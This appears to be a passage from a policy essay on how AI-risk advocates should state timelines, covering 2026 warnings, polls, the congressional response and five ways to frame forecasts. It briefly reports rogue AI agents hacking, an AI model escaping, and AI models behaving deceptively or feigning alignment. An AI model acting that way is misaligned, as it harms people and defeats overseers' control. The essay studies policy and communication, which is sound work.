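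A week after Guterres set his one-year deadline in November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He did not name a year, but he tied his plans to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, when he hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. According to Business Quarter, Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

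All of these are action deadlines. Officials echoed the urgency of the warnings without repeating Coxon's claim about the end of the decade. But officials can set an action deadline mainly to look busy, and Burnham's plan would let Britain spend 2027 negotiating principles while it has no dedicated AI law.

### What the public thought

Polls after the September warnings showed widespread concern. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier polls had also found a good deal of concern, so Coxon and Hubinger's warnings may not explain this result.

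| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January 2023 (US) | Worried that AI could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 (US) | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (US) | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The first poll predates the pause letter and the extinction statement. Concern has probably risen since then, but the table can't show by how much because the polls used different questions. More people will agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of humanity.

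Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025 but little changed from March, so most of the shift came before Coxon resigned. People might have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about daily life, but the poll shows no sign that the warnings transformed how Americans see AI.

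Support for safety rules was also high before the warnings. In September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. By May 2025, a YouGov survey for ControlAI had found that 87% of people in Britain supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. García Martínez shows this survey to parliamentarians. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In July 2023, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute had already found that 72% of American voters preferred slowing AI down.

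If most voters wanted AI rules in 2023 and Congress passed none, public support was not enough to produce legislation. Polls like these measure what people favor when asked, but they are weak evidence of whether those people would vote against a legislator who did nothing. They can still help a legislator who already wants to act defend that choice.

Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may have made regulation more popular, since people who distrust those leaders have good reason to want independent standards. It is also evidence against the view that the September warnings worked because company heads joined in. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A legislator looking for votes would therefore do better to stress misuse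 than the loss of control that worried Coxon and Hubinger.

### How much the date mattered

The resignation almost certainly set off the reaction in Congress. Solender counted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after it, although the summer's incidents and the bills themselves came earlier. But legislators may have responded to any part of the resignation letter.

The date was prominent, and Rozen quoted Coxon's line about the end of the decade when explaining the alarm for Reuters. The date may have helped the line spread in the news, which legislators read. But most of Coxon's case did not depend on the date. In Stanciuc's summary, Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they feared a competitor would move faster, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about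 the dangers of AI development* (2026) likewise gave irresponsible development as his reason for leaving.

Earlier claims with near dates had achieved much less. *AI 2027* reached a large audience in the spring of 2025, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. But neither the scenario nor Amodei's forecast of January 2025 set off a comparable rush to legislate. Undated warnings had led to the White House commitments of 2023 and ControlAI's 125 signatures. A date is therefore neither necessary for a response nor enough to produce one, though it could have made the 2026 response stronger.

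Coxon's position as an insider doesn't fully explain his effect on Congress either. Hinton's departure from Google had no such effect, and neither did Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, when he said that safety had taken second place to products. The News International argues that Congress ignored such people and listened to Coxon because Hubinger confirmed his account within hours, followed by two more Anthropic researchers. This is plausible, because a company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the serving head of its alignment research. Corroboration also removes much of the suspicion that a speaker has exaggerated, though critics can still say that the whole industry gains from alarm.

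Still, insiders had agreed before. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Congress passed no safety law. By September 2026, AI was far more capable and had caused incidents that legislators could cite. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that recent hacking by swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. The letter ARI joined that week cited the same summer incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and neither letter relied on a date for catastrophe.

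Letters to colleagues are imperfect evidence of what moved their writers. A senator privately frightened by "the end of the decade" might still cite hacking, because nobody can dispute that it happened. But if legislators think an incident is easier to defend than a predicted date, the incident still contributes to the warning's effect. The incidents also explain why policymakers were more receptive to Coxon's warning than to Hinton's.

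The date doesn't seem to have been the main reason for opposition either. Trump dismissed the whole idea of AI destroying humanity, and Johnson worried that regulation would stifle innovation, objections they could also have made to a warning without a year.

The elections initially hindered the response by taking members away from Washington when alarm was at its height and giving each party a reason to wait and see who would control the next Congress. Afterward, they made the period for legislating more predictable. Within days of the vote, Democrats were planning many bills on AI systems and data centers (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish safeguards quickly, and one senator had proposed a select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on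 AI*, 2026). In December, they were still arguing that the speed of AI development demanded action (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026).

The 2026 warnings differed from those of 2023 in the dates they gave, the seniority of the people who confirmed them, the capabilities of AI at the time, the incidents that preceded them and how near an election was. Comparing the two waves therefore can't show how much each difference contributed to the reaction. Advocates who copy only the date from Coxon's warning can't assume they will get the same reaction.

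The new Congress will have more time than the old one had in September, but it will face some of the same obstacles. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. If they want a law before the 2028 campaign begins, they will have to settle the dispute over state laws that divided supporters of regulation in September, and a more frightening timeline would not help them do that.

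## Ways of stating timelines and the case for each

Suppose an advocate wants to warn the new Congress about AI and shares the forecast of the invented forecaster in the first section. The advocate thinks there is a 17% chance that AI able to do any desk job will arrive by the end of 2028, a 52% chance by the end of 2031 and an 85% chance by the end of 2045. The advocate also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its arrival quickly leads to a catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 4% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 (0.17 × 0.25) and 21% by the end of 2045.

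A campaign slogan might turn this into "AI could soon kill us all". The advocate could express the same worry in at least five ways:

| Form | The claim rewritten |
|---|---|
| Plain short date | "By 2028 AI will be able to do any desk job, and then it could kill us all." |
| Probability with a range | "There is about a one-in-six chance of such AI by the end of 2028 and an even chance by the end of 2031, but it may take until 2045 or longer. If it comes, I see a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe." |
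| Plans for early and late arrival | "It could come in two years or in twenty. We need the power to shut down a dangerous system by next year, and we should start talks now on a treaty that may take until 2035." |
| No date | "Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at everything, and they don't know how to control it. They should not build it until they do." |
| Conditional trigger | "If tests show that an AI system can do its developer's research without human help, the developer must stop training stronger ones until inspectors find that it can control them." |

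None of the studies described so far compared these five versions with each other. Researchers have tested some of their features, such as confidence, ranges and near dates, but mostly one at a time and on other subjects, so the rest of the case for each version is inference.

### A plain short date

Dario Amodei has given dates in roughly this form, though he was mainly describing what AI would be able to do. According to Forethought, he named 2026 or 2027 as most likely, then said a month later that such AI would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030.

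A plain date is easy to remember and easy for a journalist to quote in full. Sah and colleagues' experiments suggest that stating it confidently makes people more likely to believe it, as long as nobody can check it. The date itself may add little, as in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and many people already expect advanced AI soon. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years. The confident tone may therefore help more than the date does, but none of these studies tested this on a warning about extinction.

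By the earlier arithmetic, a listener who hears the claim as nearly certain should cut their trust from 50% to about 5% if 2028 ends without such AI. A more basic reason for the advocate in the example to avoid the sentence is that they don't believe it. Changing "by 2028" to "perhaps as early as 2028" would make the sentence true, but if Ord is right about how people hear a named year, many listeners would not notice the difference.

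### A probability with a range

Daniel Kokotajlo publishes his forecasts as probabilities spread over many years, which is harder to do in conversation. One reader of Ord's essay thought that explaining a distribution to friends would take an hour, but had found that "between 2030 and 2040" struck people as pathetically vague. Another reader suggested giving three figures, since American colleges report test scores as a range and parents seem to understand them. The first reply to this suggestion was that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people.

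Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out such AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording uses no percentages, and it would also be accurate for the advocate here, who gives a 33% chance by the end of 2029 and at least 70% by the end of 2039.

Experiments moderately support stating a timeline as a range, since most found that giving a range reduced trust in the speaker little or not at all. Listeners might react as well to a range based on someone's judgment, such as 2028 to 2045, but that is a guess.

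A probability can also sound too small to matter. The advocate puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 at 4%, which many people will treat as zero. One participant in an online discussion complained that people are willing to accept even a 10% risk of extinction.

If such AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the advocate should lose only about four points of trust. The loss is larger if it still has not arrived by the end of 2035, when the advocate had given it a 70% chance and a skeptic only 10%. A listener who began undecided between the two should then have only 25% confidence in the advocate.

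### Plans for early and late arrival

Ord also starts from a wide range of dates, but his main advice is to plan for the whole range. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast to a smart policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has no idea when AI will arrive and that it could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary.

An official who hears that may simply choose the most convenient date. Forethought compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year, and carries on as usual because the experts also think it may not erupt. Ord thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until AI is already transforming the world, and by then only crude responses will be left.

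In this version, the advocate therefore gives Congress one short-term task and one long-term task. Frightening messages are more effective when they explain that the remedy works, so it makes sense to match each remedy to the time available. However, it is only an inference that two plans would persuade a legislator better than one.

One critic accepted Ord's main point about uncertainty but thought most people working on AI risk should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is more dangerous and because it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival may not help if AI comes early. The critic was advising people on what to work on, but a campaigner with ten minutes of a senator's time faces a similar choice. Mentioning plans for late arrival might give the senator an excuse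 to put off plans for early arrival.

An advocate who gives a timeline of "two years or twenty" has nothing to retract if 2028 passes without incident, and the case for treaty talks still holds. But the claim can't be proven wrong for twenty years, so a suspicious listener may decide that the advocate isn't predicting anything.

### Leaving out the date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that the danger had been "too high and too close" for at least two years, and that small changes in a forecast should not affect what advocates ask for. If they do, in her view, the proposal is probably too fragile. One reader agreed that a country facing 90% unemployment would need the same policies whether it had five years to prepare or seven. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse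 Might Be Overrated* had earlier argued that better forecasts are less useful than they first appear.

Elmore also thought that forecasts make people panic and invite them to quibble about the numbers instead of facing the evidence. She thought too many messages announce that superintelligence is coming without telling the audience what to do about it. Witte found the same lack of information about efficacy in risk messages. *Enough about AI timelines* ends by telling readers to "Talk less about timelines and more about calling your Representatives."

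A reader posting as tlevin replied that the date matters to political strategy, because advocates need to persuade different people depending on whether the current administration or its successors will make the most important decisions. tlevin also thought that most people outside the field had not absorbed how soon AI might transform the world, and that careful forecasts had already drawn governments' attention to it. A specific forecast can also reduce fatalism by giving people something more definite to respond to than a vague sense that disaster is inevitable.

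Undated demands do attract support. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about several such demands for *The AI Safety Majority*. About 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, so the true figure may be lower. In the same poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The narrative that Engagious recommends after its focus groups also gives no year. It moves from present problems such as jobs and privacy to the escape of the OpenAI model, then to future dangers, and finally to specific laws. But neither organization reported testing the same message with a date added, so it is an inference that leaving the date out loses no support.

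Giving no date only partly protects an advocate from being judged wrong about timing. Even "too close" is a claim about time, and listeners may supply a year themselves, as they did with Yudkowsky.

### A trigger instead of a date

A trigger is an event used in place of a date. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can reliably block such requests. Karnofsky (2024), who has examined which capabilities could serve as triggers, includes in these commitments a willingness to delay if the safeguards aren't ready.

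Staff at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a conditional treaty in Time. A group of countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes that AI safety institutes decide when the risk has become unacceptable.

People who disagree about timelines can support the same trigger for halting AI development. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 gives up little by agreeing to stop if it appears in 2028. This is an inference, but some opinion research is consistent with it. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until a condition is met. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding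 international agreement. Neither result shows that voters would still favor a halt once it required sacrifices from them.

A trigger cannot be discredited by a date passing, but it can still fail. If the threshold is too low, the trigger becomes a false alarm. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, which it thought could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. If the threshold is too high, the harm may come before the trigger is reached, as with the frost-warning aid that gave few false alarms but missed most of the frosts.

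Developers may also cross the line and continue anyway. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical 2020 promise to pause AI development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, so companies should pause. The example is slightly unfair, because it sets the conditions after the fact and no company had agreed to them. But it suggests that people get used to each new ability, which would make even a real promise hard to enforce.

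Naming a trigger instead of a date doesn't settle how urgently governments should act. The Time article argued that after another technical breakthrough, AGI might need only a few months of training, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. A legislator can fairly ask how likely that breakthrough is within the next two years, and the advocate needs a forecast to answer.

### The danger of peaking too early

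In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, worried that AI risk advocates had been too successful too soon. Prominent scientists and company heads were warning of extinction, and political leaders had begun to respond. His rough guess was that AI capable of such harm was 15 to 40 years away, but colleagues outside the field had the impression that it was close.

He asked what would happen if it took more than ten years. By 2028, AI would have brought benefits and some ordinary harms, the alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly, and politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. The most dangerous period would be just beginning, and people would be harder to persuade the second time. He wanted advocates to say openly that they didn't know the date and that it was quite likely more than a decade off, but that work had to start anyway because the problem was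 hard and the date might be sooner. He also advised them to cooperate with people who study AI's immediate harms, since those people would probably look right in five years.

One reader replied that even if dangerous AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would feel that advocates had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader thought progress would make people less willing to believe in the danger, because they would be enjoying powerful and apparently harmless products. A third expected that enough harm along the way, such as a chatbot seeming to contribute to a suicide, would keep people worried.

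The reply about visible progress has held up well so far. The warnings of 2023 do not look silly in December 2026, when legislators can point to rogue AI agents and most Americans are concerned about human survival. But AI has advanced faster than someone with Ó hÉigeartaigh's timelines would have expected, so these years have not shown what would happen if progress were slow, which was the case he worried about.

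According to a reader of Elmore's post, the researcher Carl Shulman has raised a similar concern about policy. Pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that nobody can time the right moment, and that an accident will help the case for a pause mainly if people have already heard of the idea. Another reader quoted Evan Hubinger's 2022 argument that political influence grows with each success, so there is no point in saving it up. Kingdon's account of policy windows supports Elmore, because a proposal has to be ready before the window opens. Hubinger's argument gives weaker support for starting early, because it is about successes, and an early campaign may fail many times before it has one.

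Others object that the cautious language Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended would not move anyone to act. In a later discussion, one participant thought it very hard to get urgent political action if every statement stresses uncertainty, and believed that only technical people hold overconfidence against a speaker. The second claim is doubtful, since David Sacks is a policymaker, and so is the senior Democrat who thought extreme predictions undermine the people who make them.

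Climate campaigners had a similar dispute. In *Wedges Reaffirmed* (2011), the Princeton professor Robert Socolow urged advocates of prompt action to concede that climate science was incomplete. Grist's *Can't take politics out of politics* (2011) quotes the environmentalist David Hawkins, who saw no evidence that a more nuanced message would increase public demand for action or soften business groups' opposition. Hawkins was talking mainly about admitting that climate policy is hard work, and he thought campaigners should admit it anyway. The article itself argued that the cause needed a social movement with intensity and money.

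Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, which gives the critics of hedging some support. But an advocate can be uncertain about the date and still be blunt about the demand, as ControlAI was in its statement to British legislators, which gave no timeline.

### Candor and strategy

An advocate who chooses among these versions purely for effect is doing what critics accuse the whole movement of doing. The choice also depends on what the advocate believes. If someone is 95% sure that dangerous AI will arrive by 2028, it is honest to give that date, and giving a range that extends to 2045 would be feigning doubt. One participant in the discussion of false alarms openly put the chance that superhuman AI would end in disaster at about 90%, and accepted that people might later call this crying wolf, since outcomes with a one-in-ten chance aren't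 that uncommon.

An advocate who leaves out a date isn't always hiding one. Elmore wrote that she didn't particularly endorse any timeline, partly because she didn't think it affected what to do, so she conceals little by not giving a date. It is harder to defend an advocate who privately expects a catastrophe by 2030 but tells a Senate committee only that the country is unprepared. If the committee is choosing between a law that takes two years and a treaty that takes nine, the advocate is withholding an estimate that bears directly on the choice.

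Private views also tend to get out. Coxon has already claimed that AI executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If campaigners turn out to have softened their forecasts too, listeners may wonder what else they have adjusted. Another participant in an online discussion argued that a society can't understand a problem when the specialists are visibly shading the truth for complicated reasons. This participant thought specialists should say what they believe or leave the conversation, because they have so often misjudged what the public will tolerate.

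Exaggeration is just as risky. Suppose the advocate with the 17% forecast tells reporters that the AI will arrive by 2028, and the original figure becomes public in 2029. People who might have forgiven a mistaken forecast would then have evidence that the advocate lied. None of the experiments described so far measured how audiences react when they learn that a speaker softened or inflated a forecast.

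An advocate can be honest without opening every speech with a probability distribution. The advocate in the example could reasonably campaign for a trigger and leave the date out of the leaflet. If a senator then asks when the AI is likely to arrive, the advocate should say that nobody knows, but that their own estimate is about an even chance by the end of 2031.
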